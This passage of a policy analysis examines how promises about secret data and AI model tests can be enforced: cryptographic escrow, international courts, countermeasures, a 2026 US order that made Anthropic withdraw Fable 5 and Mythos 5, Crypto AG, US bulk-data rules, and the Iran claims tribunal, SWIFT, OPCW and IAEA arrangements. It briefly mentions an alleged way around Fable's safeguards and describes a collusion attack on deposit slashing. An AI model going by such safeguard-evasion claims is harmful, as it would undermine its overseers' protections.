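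Deposits are more promising for protecting the accuracy of results. If several operators run the same calculation and one gives a different answer, the network can investigate and punish the one at fault. But each extra operator who handles a secret might leak it. If each of 20 operators has an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one leak is 64 per cent. Adding operators to make answers more reliable therefore makes secrets less safe, unless the network splits the data so that no operator holds all of it.

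Even where proof exists, someone has to confiscate the deposit. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) analyses networks in which the operators confirm every transaction, including the one that takes away a deposit. If enough of them join an attack, they can refuse to confirm their own punishment. The paper describes a way for operators to find out whether enough others are willing to join before they risk anything. It also shows that, if operators act only for profit, the attack can make money however large the deposits are. Conspirators can also post a second deposit with one another, which they forfeit if anyone betrays the group.

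The result is theoretical, and the paper is not meant to provide an attack that anybody could launch. But the point about independence holds for deposits of any kind, including any that states might place with each other. The person who decides whether to confiscate the money must not be the person who would lose it.

### Can software enforce the agreement?

*zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) makes the most ambitious case for technology, proposing that contracting parties move from trust in paper to "cryptographic trust". In this design, a buyer and a seller translate their contract into a program, sign it and lock the price on a blockchain. When the work is finished, an enclave compares data about the work with the terms and calculates how far the seller complied, as a fraction between 0 and 1. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the information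 behind it, lets the blockchain check the outcome while the terms stay secret. The seller then receives that fraction of the price and the buyer gets the rest back. Generating the proof took about 2.2 seconds on a laptop.

For some promises, locking up the money in advance would work better than a court. The hospital and the company could lock the fee for their test so that it would be released when the enclave produced a valid accuracy report. Neither could then refuse to pay, whichever country they were in.

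Liu and Green's detailed example, a rental deposit, shows a limit of the method. The tenant locks up the deposit, and at the end of the lease the landlord submits an inspection report. If the tenant accepts the report, the program returns the money, but if the tenant disputes it, the deposit stays locked until an arbitrator signs a decision. No program can tell whether the tenant scratched the floor, so a person has to judge the question that people are most likely to fight about. The design also assumes that nobody physically tampers with the enclave, which seems optimistic after 2025 if one of the parties, or someone a party could bribe, has access to the machine.

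The data use agreement would run into the same problem sooner. A program could hold the €500,000 that the company would owe if it disclosed patient records, but somebody would have to confirm that a disclosure had happened and that the company was responsible before the program could release the money. The money would also have to stay locked for as long as a leak might still be discovered, which few startups could afford. A contract requires only the company's promise to pay, but the other party would have to collect the money later.

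Other researchers and lawyers expect technology to narrow what contracts must cover. Massey's finding that even the technically strongest clean rooms need a careful contract supports this view, as does the experience of the blockchain networks. These networks had removed contracts and courts almost completely, but when the hardware failed they turned to companies such as Microsoft, which have addresses, customers and lawyers. The opposite view is right about promises that a program can check from start to finish, such as payment on delivery or a limit on the number of queries. Such promises need little court enforcement if the enclave stays secure.

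The hospital can therefore shorten the clauses about which program may run. It should focus instead on the terms for how the company uses the report, on the auditor, and on the contact for informants.

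## Why can states not rely on the same contracts and courts?

Two rival states have no equivalent of the well-known companies that the blockchain networks fell back on. Suppose one state lets the other examine a secret AI model inside an enclave, under a treaty that forbids copying, and the other's intelligence service copies the model anyway. The injured state would need a court with power over both states, evidence from inside that intelligence service, and property it could seize, and it might get none of these.

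### No court without consent

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can decide a dispute between states only if they have agreed to let it. They can agree for a single dispute, accept its jurisdiction in a treaty, or make a general declaration that covers future disputes. A little over 70 states have made such a declaration, many with exceptions for matters such as national security. Of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, only Britain has one in force.

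The two rivals could name the court in their treaty, but a state can often withdraw its consent for future disputes. The United States did so in 2005 for disputes about consular rights, a year after it lost a case over Mexicans on death row. The treaty should at least preserve the court's power to rule on anything that happened before a withdrawal.

A ruling is also hard to enforce against a powerful state. In 1986 the ICJ held that the United States had broken international law by supporting the Contra rebels in Nicaragua and mining the country's harbours. The United States had already stopped taking part in the case. Under the UN Charter, the winning state can ask the Security Council to enforce a judgment. Nicaragua did so, and the United States vetoed the resolution. Nicaragua dropped its claim for compensation in 1991, after a change of government.

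### Suing in a national court, and collecting

National courts hear some claims against foreign states, mostly commercial ones. US courts classify an act by its nature rather than its purpose, so a contract to buy army boots counts as commercial. If a foreign ministry rented a clean room and did not pay, the provider could probably sue.

A claim about spying would be much harder. In 2017 a US appeals court rejected a lawsuit by an American in Maryland who alleged that Ethiopia had infected his computer with spyware. The court held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the wrong had taken place abroad. An English judge let a similar claim against Saudi Arabia go ahead in 2022, but under an exception for personal injury and damage to physical property, which would not cover the copying of an algorithm.

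A claimant who wins then has to find something to seize. Embassies, warships and usually central bank reserves are immune from seizure, which leaves mainly property that the state uses for business. In 2012 NML Capital, an investment fund that held defaulted Argentine bonds, persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy training ship, but an international tribunal ordered Ghana to release it that December. Argentina settled with the fund in 2016, largely because an American court had barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it paid the fund too. As with Hytera, the threat to future business worked better than trying to seize assets. That threat would be weaker between two rivals that have already cut much of their trade with each other.

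### Files that no judge will see

Propel won its case with the help of Phillips 66's own emails. The ICJ can ask a state for documents, but if the state refuses, the court's statute only requires it to take formal note of the refusal. In a case decided in 1949, about British warships that had struck mines off Albania, Britain withheld naval orders as secret, and the court did not hold this against it. In 2007, in a case about genocide in Bosnia, the court declined to ask Serbia for complete copies of defence council minutes that Serbia had partly blacked out.

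The 1949 judgment did allow a claimant state to rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence when the other state has exclusive control of the territory in question. An injured state could argue that this should also apply to a data centre on its rival's soil. It would still have to show that the rival's next model did not resemble its own simply because of published research or good engineers.

National courts may also be unable to get the evidence they need. The US government can invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a lawsuit. China's Data Security Law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts without official permission, so a foreign company suing a Chinese participant might not get even ordinary development records.

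One dispute about spying did reach The Hague, thanks to an informant. Timor-Leste alleged that Australia had bugged its cabinet offices in 2004, while the two countries were negotiating over undersea gas. The informant, a former Australian intelligence officer, was its main witness. In December 2013 Australian agents searched the office of Timor-Leste's lawyer and seized documents, and the authorities took away the witness's passport. The ICJ ordered Australia to keep the documents sealed and to stop interfering with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers. Australia later returned the documents, and in 2018 the two countries signed a new border treaty.

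The law helped Timor-Leste against Australia, a much larger country. But Australia had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance, and the judges never ruled on the bugging itself.

### Is spying a breach at all?

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general, and nearly every state that can spy does so. Some lawyers conclude that international law permits it, because states may do what no rule forbids. Others argue that an agent who works secretly on another state's territory violates its sovereignty. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by international law experts of how the law applies to cyber operations, holds that spying by computer is not unlawful in itself, but the method used may be.

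Governments also disagree about whether cyber intrusions violate sovereignty. France's defence ministry said in 2019 that an unauthorised intrusion into French computer systems can violate French sovereignty. Britain's attorney general had argued in 2018 that international law has no separate rule of sovereignty for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. On the British view, secretly copying an AI model might not break international law, although the spies would have committed crimes under the owner's national law. Prosecuting them is usually impossible. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies, but it has never brought them to trial.

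Two states can sign a treaty that makes the copying a breach between them, whatever the general law on espionage. The treaty should name the forbidden acts, such as trying to extract the model or tampering with the machine, and state that the ban covers intelligence services. The most relevant precedent, a 2015 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents, is much weaker. It was a political commitment that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by computer to give its companies a commercial advantage. It did not cover spying for national security, and either state would probably describe its interest in the other's most capable models as a matter of national security.

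### Suspension and countermeasures

If the injured state can establish a breach, it has remedies that don't require a court. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets it suspend or end a two-party treaty after a "material breach", which includes the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. The state must normally give written notice and wait three months, unless the matter is especially urgent.

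Suspending the treaty is a reasonable threat when both sides expect years of further benefits, but it is nearly worthless for a single test. Once the rival has copied the model, ending the treaty releases the owner from its own promises but does not make the model secret again.

The injured state can also take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful, such as withholding landing rights it owes under another treaty. The *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts*, completed by the UN's International Law Commission in 2001, are the usual statement of the rules. They are not a treaty, but courts often rely on them. Countermeasures may not involve force or breach basic human rights. They must aim to make the other state comply, not to punish it, and should be reversible where possible. Except in an emergency, the injured state must first demand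 compliance and offer to negotiate.

Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury. This requirement causes the same difficulty as the rule against penalties in private contracts. If the injury is *D*, the rival's gain is *G* and the chance of proving the breach is *p*, a response worth about *D* deters the rival only if

*p* × *D* > *G*.

Suppose the rival gains $1 billion and the chance of proof, *p*, is 30 per cent. The injury would then have to exceed about $3.3 billion. But the owner of a copied model still has the model, so its loss may well be smaller than the rival's gain, in which case even certain proof would not be enough. These figures are invented, and governments rarely value secrets in dollars, but *p* is likely to be low when the suspect is a secret service.

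The injured state also judges its own case. If it blames the wrong state, its countermeasures are unlawful, and the other side may respond in kind. A government can avoid that risk with measures that are unfriendly but lawful, such as expelling diplomats or refusing new technology licences. It does not have to prove a breach to use these measures or keep them strictly proportionate. They are probably the more realistic threat between rivals, although a state that has already used most of them has few left to threaten.

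### When a government overrules the contract

Two companies in rival states might instead sign a private contract that names a neutral court, but either government could still stop its own company from honoring the contract.

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic in a letter to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. A former White House adviser said that someone had found a dangerous way around Fable's safeguards and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that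 the technique revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find.

The order's legal basis was uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to all foreigners. It also gives a reason to doubt that access counts as an export, which is that a user receives answers and never the model. Rozenshtein finds the authority plausible on its face, but notes that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, because they had not traditionally covered it. A customer sued on 23 June. None of this helped foreign users on the first evening, because Anthropic complied before objecting, as most companies would.

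The order also affected public bodies. The EU secured an offer of access to Mythos in early June after weeks of negotiation, but lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). Chatham House notes that such limits on foreign access also shut out allies' AI safety institutes, the bodies most likely to run a test for another state. Britain and the EU asked for exemptions, as Chandler reported in *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* (2026). The EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

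The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and cooperate with the government on protocols for future models. The department can bring the restrictions back if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks these commitments (Sobhan, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, 2026). In October a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, argued that export controls can keep AI companies in line (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

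In August the Trump administration reportedly completed a framework for releasing powerful models but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026), a Lawfare article by the same author, lists among the unanswered questions whether the framework rules out sharing models with foreign governments. An American company that promises a foreign state access to a model may therefore not know whether it will be allowed to keep that promise.

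The law firm Bristows advises contract lawyers to reconsider clauses on export controls, suspension and force majeure (which excuses a party when outside events prevent it from performing). These clauses determine who bears the loss, but they can't restore access. AWS's standard terms contain an exception for government orders to disclose data.

China's government has comparable powers. Its National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work, and a contract with a foreign hospital does not exempt a Chinese company from that duty.

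### Crypto AG

The June order became public, but a foreign customer has more to fear from a supplier that continues its normal service while secretly helping the other side.

Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, sold cipher machines to more than 120 governments, which used them to encrypt diplomatic and military messages. In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's BND secretly bought the company, hiding their ownership behind a foundation in Liechtenstein. They then had it sell many customers machines with weakened encryption, so that American and German codebreakers could read their messages. The BND left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. Greg Miller of the Washington Post published the story in February 2020 with German and Swiss broadcasters, drawing on the two agencies' internal histories.

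Customers had grounds for suspicion well before that. In 1986 President Reagan spoke publicly about intercepted messages from Libya, which used Crypto AG's machines. Iran arrested one of the company's salesmen in 1992 and held him for nine months, though he did not know who owned the company. Other governments kept buying the machines, partly because they could not prove their suspicions.

Attestation would only have confirmed that a machine was running the weakened program, so it would not have exposed the operation. The designers of later machines wanted weaknesses that would pass the usual statistical tests and look like honest mistakes if found. Publishing the design and letting each side's experts examine it would help much more, though they might still miss a well-hidden flaw.

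There is no public evidence that an intelligence service controls AMD, Intel or NVIDIA in this way. But a state that relies on their chips cannot rule it out by reading a contract, and Swiss neutrality did not protect Crypto AG's customers. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines because they distrusted the company's Western connections. A rival state is likely to distrust American enclaves too, with good reason.

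### Where US law still accepts a promise

The United States has set out in some detail when a foreign party's promise about data is good enough. Its rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR part 202, took effect in April 2025, and its audit and reporting duties followed that October. eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* shows the rule in force in mid-July 2026, and *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026) describes it as fully effective in August. The Justice Department's *Data Security* page calls the programme "effectively export controls".

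The rule names six "countries of concern": Russia, Iran, Venezuela, North Korea, Cuba and China, and it treats Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It also applies to "covered persons", such as companies based in those countries, companies at least half owned by such companies, and people who live there.

| Dealing by a US person | Treatment, unless an exemption or licence applies |
|---|---|
| Selling or licensing bulk sensitive data to a covered person | Banned |
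| Giving a covered person access to bulk genomic or similar biological data, or to the samples behind them | Banned |
| Giving a covered person access to other bulk data through a vendor, employment or investment agreement | Allowed with security measures, a written compliance programme, a yearly independent audit and records kept for ten years |
| Selling or licensing bulk data to any other foreign person | Allowed if the contract forbids resale to covered persons and the US party reports violations |

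Only the last row relies mainly on a promise. CustomsMobile's *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer* reproduces section 202.302, which sets out the exact condition. A French company can buy the data if it signs a clause against passing it on, but a Chinese company can't, partly because its own government could order it to break the promise. The rule also puts the penalties on the American side, where courts can enforce them. They are a civil fine of up to $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, and up to 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

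Anderson and colleagues describe enforcement as active, but the cases they list are private lawsuits under a separate law against intercepting communications. One survived a motion to dismiss in June 2026. It is therefore still hard to judge how much effect the government's own penalties have in practice.

Suppose the hospital in the heart failure example is American and the company is Chinese. Health data counts as "bulk" if it includes records on more than 10,000 US persons within twelve months, so a test on exactly 10,000 patients would fall just below the threshold. Above it, the result could depend on who pays whom. If the company pays for access to the records, the arrangement looks like data brokerage, which the rule bans. Corporate Compliance Insights defines data brokerage as selling data, licensing access to it or a similar commercial transaction. If the hospital hires the company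 to supply an algorithm, the arrangement looks like a vendor agreement, which the rule allows with security measures. Removing names makes no difference, because the rule also covers de-identified data.

*Security Requirements for Restricted Transactions* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, sets out those measures. A hospital may combine techniques such as encryption, aggregation and added noise, provided that together they "fully and effectively" prevent covered persons from accessing identifiable or decryptable data. Covered persons may not have access to the encryption keys, and nobody may store the keys in a country of concern. Any aggregate figure must draw on at least the bulk number of records. This minimum is far stricter than the one in the Medicare contract, which allows a figure that describes eleven patients.

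CISA also gives an example in which a covered person may not take part in a privacy-preserving computation "that requires trusted parties", which could exclude many clean rooms. The agency may have meant methods that fail if one participant cheats. But an enclave also requires trust in the chip maker and in whoever houses the server, so a cautious lawyer would ask the Justice Department before relying on one. If a combination of measures turns out not to prevent access, it no longer counts as protection for future dealings, so a hospital that relied on an enclave would have to reconsider after a successful attack.

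The rule exempts the US government's official business, as well as transfers that certain international agreements require or authorise. An American agency could therefore arrange a joint test with a rival state even where an American hospital or AI company could not lawfully do so by private contract.

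## What have states used in place of courts?

Governments often keep promises that nobody could force them to keep. They may want the next delivery, have money held by someone else, or expect the other side to respond in kind. Four arrangements between states show how much such motives can achieve. Two protect secrets from international inspectors, and one controls how American officials search European bank data. The fourth protected money, and is the only one that required a state to put down a deposit.

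### When an agreement enforces itself

No outsider intervenes in the kind of deal described by Telser (1980), in *A Theory of Self-Enforcing Agreements*. Each party stops if, and only if, it gains more by stopping now than it expects to gain, in present value, by carrying on. Suppose a breach brings an immediate gain of *G*, and honest dealing brings *B* every year. Let δ (delta) be today's value of one dollar of next year's benefit, allowing both for the delay and for the chance that the dealings end anyway. A party keeps its promise as long as

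*G* ≤ *B*(δ + δ² + δ³ + …) = *B*δ / (1 − δ).

If *B* is $10 million and δ is 0.9, future cooperation is worth $90 million, and a breach is profitable only if it brings in more than that. If δ falls to 0.5, future cooperation is worth only $10 million. Two governments that expect to be at war next year have a very low δ.

If both sides know which exchange will be the last, neither has a reason to comply in it. The threat of losing that exchange therefore doesn't deter a breach in the one before. The same reasoning applies to each earlier exchange, so cooperation fails from the start. As in the deterrence model, the victim also has to notice a breach, because an undetected thief keeps collecting *B*.

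A party can make its promise more believable by handing over something it would hate to lose. Williamson (1983), in *Credible Commitments*, calls this a hostage, by analogy with the kings who once exchanged their children. Two conditions have to hold:

- The giver must expect to lose more than it gains. If the hostage is worth *H* to the giver and *p* is the chance of losing it after a breach, then *pH* must exceed *G*.
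- The holder must not want to keep the hostage for its own sake. If it is worth more to the holder than honest dealing is, the holder will invent a breach.

Williamson gives the example of a king who must send one of his two daughters as a hostage and loves them equally. He should send the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. This limits how well hostages can replace a court, because a hostage that is worthless to the holder can deter a breach but cannot compensate for one. Money can do both, but it also tempts the holder, so the two sides need a third party to look after it.

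Keohane (1986), in *Reciprocity in international relations*, points out that cooperation between states must be compatible with sovereignty and self-help. He distinguishes specific reciprocity, in which named partners exchange things of equal value, from diffuse reciprocity, in which states follow shared standards and expect the benefits to even out over time.

Specific reciprocity works if each side can see what the other did and has something comparable to withhold. But if one side mistakes an accident for a breach, the two can fall into a cycle of retaliation. Diffuse reciprocity tolerates accidents better, but it requires states that expect to remain in the same group and value their standing in it, which rivals seldom do.

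### The account that Iran had to refill

In November 1979 Iranian students occupied the US embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. The Algiers Declarations of 19 January 1981 ended the crisis. Iran released its 52 American hostages, the United States released most of the assets, and a tribunal in The Hague took over each side's claims against the other (McAsey, 2016, *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal*). Each government appoints three of the nine arbitrators, and those six normally choose the other three.

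In this bargain, American companies gave up US court orders that had let them seize Iranian property as security for their claims, and got the Security Account instead. The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal's *Decision No. DEC 130-A28-FT* (2000) describes how the account worked. The United States moved about $8 billion of Iran's money into escrow in January 1981 and a further $2.038 billion that August. Of the second sum, $1 billion went into the account and the rest went to Iran. Whenever awards reduced the balance below $500 million, Iran had to top it up promptly, and could use the interest to do so. This duty would end only when the tribunal's president certified that Iran had paid every award against it, and Iran would then get back whatever remained.

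A Dutch bank, rather than either rival, held the money in an account in the name of Algeria's central bank, according to the Dutch treaty series, Tractatenblad (1981). A successful claimant therefore did not have to look for Iranian property that could be seized despite state immunity.

The arrangement worked well for private claimants. About 4,700 private American claims produced awards of more than $2.5 billion, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal*, an archived web page. A later State Department statement, reproduced by The Jewish Press (2016), says that the tribunal resolved all of them within its first 20 years. Since the account started with $1 billion, most of the money must have come from later deposits and interest. Iran settled claims under $250,000 separately, for a lump sum in 1990, and an American programme examined 3,066 of them and approved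 1,066. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* reports that those whose claims were approved received their full principal and about 35 per cent of their interest.

Iran stopped meeting its duty to refill the account while the tribunal was still operating. On 5 November 1992, after some large awards, the balance fell to $253.6 million, and Iran did not restore it. The United States complained in January 1993, filed a claim that September and got a decision in December 2000. In the meantime, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal (1996) recorded a settlement that put part of a $70 million payment to Iran into the Security Account, but the balance still did not reach $500 million.

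Iran argued, reasonably, that the account already held several times what anyone could need, because only two private claims were left by the time of the hearing, worth at most $62 million before interest. It also pointed to lower oil prices and its war with Iraq, and it promised to pay if the money ran short. The arbitrators replied that the text required $500 million, even if a smaller amount would be enough. The two governments could have agreed to reduce the guarantee as the claims shrank, but they had not. The arbitrators found Iran in breach since late 1992 but declined to order a payment because they expected Iran to comply.

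Iran did not comply, so the United States returned to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. It asked the arbitrators to order Iran to refill the account and to suspend Iran's own claims until it paid. In *Decision No. DEC 132-A33-FT* (2004), the arbitrators formally requested that Iran refill the account but said they had no power to enforce their decisions. They refused to suspend Iran's claims because their job was to decide claims.

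Telser's condition explains this. In the 1980s Iran still faced thousands of claims and had a new arrangement to preserve. By 1992 most of the private claims had gone, so Iran gained the use of about $246 million by not renewing the deposit and lost almost nothing. The only thing it still wanted from the tribunal was a ruling on its own claims against the United States, worth billions of dollars. The suspension would have put that ruling at risk, but the arbitrators refused to allow it. How well a renewable deposit works therefore depends on the sanction for failing to renew it.

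The shortfall doesn't seem to have left any private claimant unpaid. In 2003 Iran's agent told the arbitrators, who recorded the statement, that Iran had satisfied every award to an American national. So the money already in the account protected these claimants, even though Iran didn't keep its promise to add more.

The United States deposited nothing comparable, and Iran has had to wait much longer. In January 2016 the United States agreed to return $400 million that Iran had paid before the revolution, plus about $1.3 billion in interest. The first $400 million arrived in cash just as Iran was releasing American prisoners, and critics called it a ransom. A legal article on Mondaq reports that in 2020 the arbitrators ordered the United States to pay about $29 million more and to return some property, including a Stradivarius violin. It is unclear whether the United States has complied.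 The arbitrators heard Iran's largest remaining case in 2019 and were still deliberating when the article appeared.

The two governments have since fought a war that began on 28 February 2026. CNA's *Iran seeks US$290 billion in damages against the US* (2026) reports a new, far larger Iranian demand, after a June memorandum that mentioned at least $300 billion for rebuilding Iran. There is no deposit from which such a demand could be paid.

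### European overseers inside the US Treasury

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury secretly began ordering SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries payment messages between banks, to hand over records for terrorism investigations. SWIFT kept a complete copy of its messages in the United States, so the Treasury didn't need European permission. After SWIFT divided its system into American and European zones in January 2010, the Treasury had to negotiate. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement and accepted a stricter one, which took effect on 1 August 2010.

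The fullest recent account is the European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022), which covers December 2018 to November 2021. The controls work as follows:

1. The Treasury normally sends SWIFT a request each month for certain types of message from certain regions. Europol, the EU's police agency, gets a copy and the supporting documents.
2. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible. SWIFT may and must hand over the data only after Europol confirms this.
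3. An American analyst who wants to search the data must first enter the evidence that links the target to terrorism.
4. Overseers check every search. SWIFT employs three of them full time, and the European Commission appoints another. They can ask for more evidence or block the search, and the Treasury passes on no results until they have finished.
5. The system deletes data after five years unless an analyst has extracted them, and auditors working for SWIFT verify the deletion.

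In those three years Europol approved 33 requests, taking two days on average, and never had to ask for more information. Analysts ran 29,807 searches. The overseers questioned 697 of them and blocked 114, about 0.4 per cent of the total, as too broad. The low share blocked could mean that the analysts were careful or that the overseers were lenient. Either way, outsiders have stopped American counter-terrorism searches on American premises. The workload was manageable, at roughly 40 searches per working day.

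The visiting reviewers provided much weaker assurance than the resident overseers. They examined 20 searches and found no violation. Even with full details of those searches, 20 clean results would rule out only a violation rate above 14 per cent, or about 4,100 searches, with 95 per cent confidence. But the Treasury withheld some details because investigations were still under way. The reviewers signed secrecy agreements backed by criminal or civil penalties, and the Treasury checked their report for classified material before publication. They also skipped a demonstration of the search system, mainly because most of them had taken part in the previous review.

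Still, the reviews have become more thorough. In its second review, the European Commission (2012) said that the review team had not checked the system or its log files, whereas the 2022 team could choose its sample from the logs of all searches. In an early review, the Commission asked for the overall volume of data to be made public. The Treasury still refuses, saying that terrorists could work out which messages it collects.

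Auditors can miss mistakes even when they are watching. In September 2020 the Treasury discovered raw data that it should already have deleted. Somebody had accidentally saved the data while moving files to new storage, and SWIFT's auditors had watched the copying without noticing. The Treasury reported the mistake itself and deleted the data a week later, this time with the auditors checking for backups as well. Analysts could not have searched the leftover data, so the harm was probably small.

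Europol checks the American requests for data, but it has a reason to approve them because it wants the leads. Almost half of the leads from all searches go to Europol, and in the same three years it submitted 52 search requests of its own and forwarded 456 from EU governments. In 2011 the body that then supervised Europol's data protection found the American requests too abstract to check properly, though the paperwork has improved since. The European Commission acknowledges the conflict of interest to some extent, since it insists that Europol keep its cooperation with the Americans separate from its checks.

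The same benefits help make the agreement self-enforcing. Each side wants next month's exchange, so Telser's condition holds comfortably, and neither knows of a last round. Either side can suspend the agreement at once if the other breaks it. For the Treasury, that would mean no new data from SWIFT's European zone. The threat is limited because the Treasury would still have up to five years of data it had already received. The agreement requires no deposit and sets no sum for damages.

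In 2013 the EU had to decide whether to use this threat. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, suggested that the agency was tapping SWIFT directly. In October the European Parliament voted by 280 to 254 to call for suspension, but it could not impose one. The European Commission held formal consultations, received written assurances from the US and announced in November that it had found no breach. The Treasury repeated in 2022 that no US agency had collected SWIFT's European data outside the agreement. The overseers could not confirm this, because they see every search in the Treasury's system but would not be able to detect a wiretap elsewhere.

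Individuals have gained little from the agreement's promises of redress. By the time of the 2022 report, nobody had brought a claim in the United States. People would normally not know that the Treasury had searched their records, and the right of access does not entitle them to learn whether their data were in the system. The European Commission nevertheless said it was satisfied overall. That seems fair for the searches but less so for what happens to the data afterwards. Analysts find most of the messages they open useless and close them within seconds. Yet the system counted these messages as "extracted" data, and the reviewers got no assurance that the Treasury would ever delete them. The Treasury was working on a fix, but no later review appears to have been published.

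### Secrets in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and lets inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit ordinary chemical plants as well as military sites. The treaty has an annex on confidentiality because a company's production methods could be very valuable to a competitor, and an inspector might previously have worked for one.

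The annex is meant to limit what inspectors learn in the first place. The OPCW may ask only for the minimum it needs, and a state can classify whatever it supplies. Staff sign secrecy agreements that bind them for five years after they leave. The inspected state can examine the inspectors' equipment on arrival. In a challenge inspection, which one state can demand of another at short notice, the host may cover displays, log off computers and restrict chemical analysis to whether a listed substance, such as a nerve agent, is present, so that the results don't reveal the plant's other products. No state has demanded a challenge inspection, so nobody has tested the strictest of these rules in a real dispute.

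If a secret gets out, the organisation's director-general investigates and can discipline the employee. In a serious case, he can also waive the employee's immunity from prosecution. Under the annex, however, the OPCW itself is not liable for leaks by its staff. A Confidentiality Commission, with 20 members drawn equally from five regional groups, exists to consider disputes between a state and the organisation, but it does not appear to have heard any cases.

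The docket may be empty because the secrecy rules work. They probably do work fairly well, since the OPCW has inspected industrial sites thousands of times without a public scandal over stolen formulas. But a company whose formula turned up abroad would struggle to prove that it came from an inspector. It would also have to persuade its government to complain, and could expect no damages from the OPCW even if it won. The United States has partly filled this gap with a 1998 statute that lets companies claim compensation from the American government for losses that inspectors cause. The statute also requires the government to try to recover the money from those responsible.

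No known failure of secrecy at the OPCW has involved a company's formulas. In 2019, internal documents questioning the organisation's findings about a chemical attack in Douma, Syria, appeared online. Investigators appointed by the director-general concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had deliberately breached confidentiality. Both had already left, so the organisation could not dismiss them. Their supporters called them whistle-blowers, but the director-general rejected that description. A staff secrecy agreement can thus be used against a dissenter as well as a thief, and the organisation that decides which one it is dealing with is also the one the leak embarrasses.

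In April 2018 Dutch intelligence officers caught four Russian military intelligence agents trying to break into the OPCW's wireless network with equipment hidden in a car beside its headquarters in The Hague. Russia was a member of the organisation and had signed its confidentiality annex. The Netherlands expelled the four men, and the United States later charged them, but none has stood trial. The host country's security service stopped a breach that nothing in the annex would have prevented.

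### Iran's quarrel with the nuclear inspectors

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its agreement with Iran, in force since 1974, requires it to take every precaution to protect industrial and other secrets. The agency may not pass on what it learns, except to its governing board and to staff who need the information. Iran can reject individual inspectors. It can take disputes about the agreement, except those about the board's findings, to three arbitrators. Each side chooses one arbitrator, and those two choose the third.

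Iran has accused the IAEA of leaks for many years. The milder of its two kinds of accusation is that confidential reports reach journalists. This is plainly true, since news agencies often quote the reports on Iran within hours of their circulation. But the reports go to many governments, so a leak does not show that an inspector was responsible.

The more serious accusation is that the agency's work has helped Iran's enemies kill scientists and sabotage factories. In June 2021 an attack damaged a workshop at Karaj that made centrifuge parts, and Iranian officials suggested the saboteurs had used the agency's surveillance cameras. The agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, called this absurd. At a press conference that December he showed one of the cameras and explained that it could not transmit. The agency also gave Iran a sample camera to examine in front of agency inspectors, and Iran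 then allowed new cameras. The examination let Iran test the claim without trusting Grossi, though it could not show whether an inspector had leaked information.

That suspicion has some historical basis. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had hidden eavesdropping equipment in the systems of the UN commission disarming Iraq, without the commission's knowledge. The Security Council replaced the commission that December.

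Secrets have also leaked from inspectors to the states they inspect. In May 2025 the IAEA reported conclusive evidence that Iran had collected and analysed highly confidential agency documents. A state that obtains such documents learns which questions to prepare for, so inspectors lose their advantage. The agency could report this to its board, but it could not fine Iran or get the documents back.

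Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites and killed a number of its scientists in June 2025, and the United States bombed three of the sites. Iranian media claimed to have Israeli documents showing that the International Atomic Energy Agency had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists, but nobody outside Iran has confirmed this. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, rejected a related charge that his reports had prepared the way for the war. On 2 July Iran put into force a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the remaining inspectors left within days.

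The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on terms for resuming inspections. Iran declared the agreement void after the board demanded more information in November. When war broke out again in February 2026, inspectors had still not verified what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

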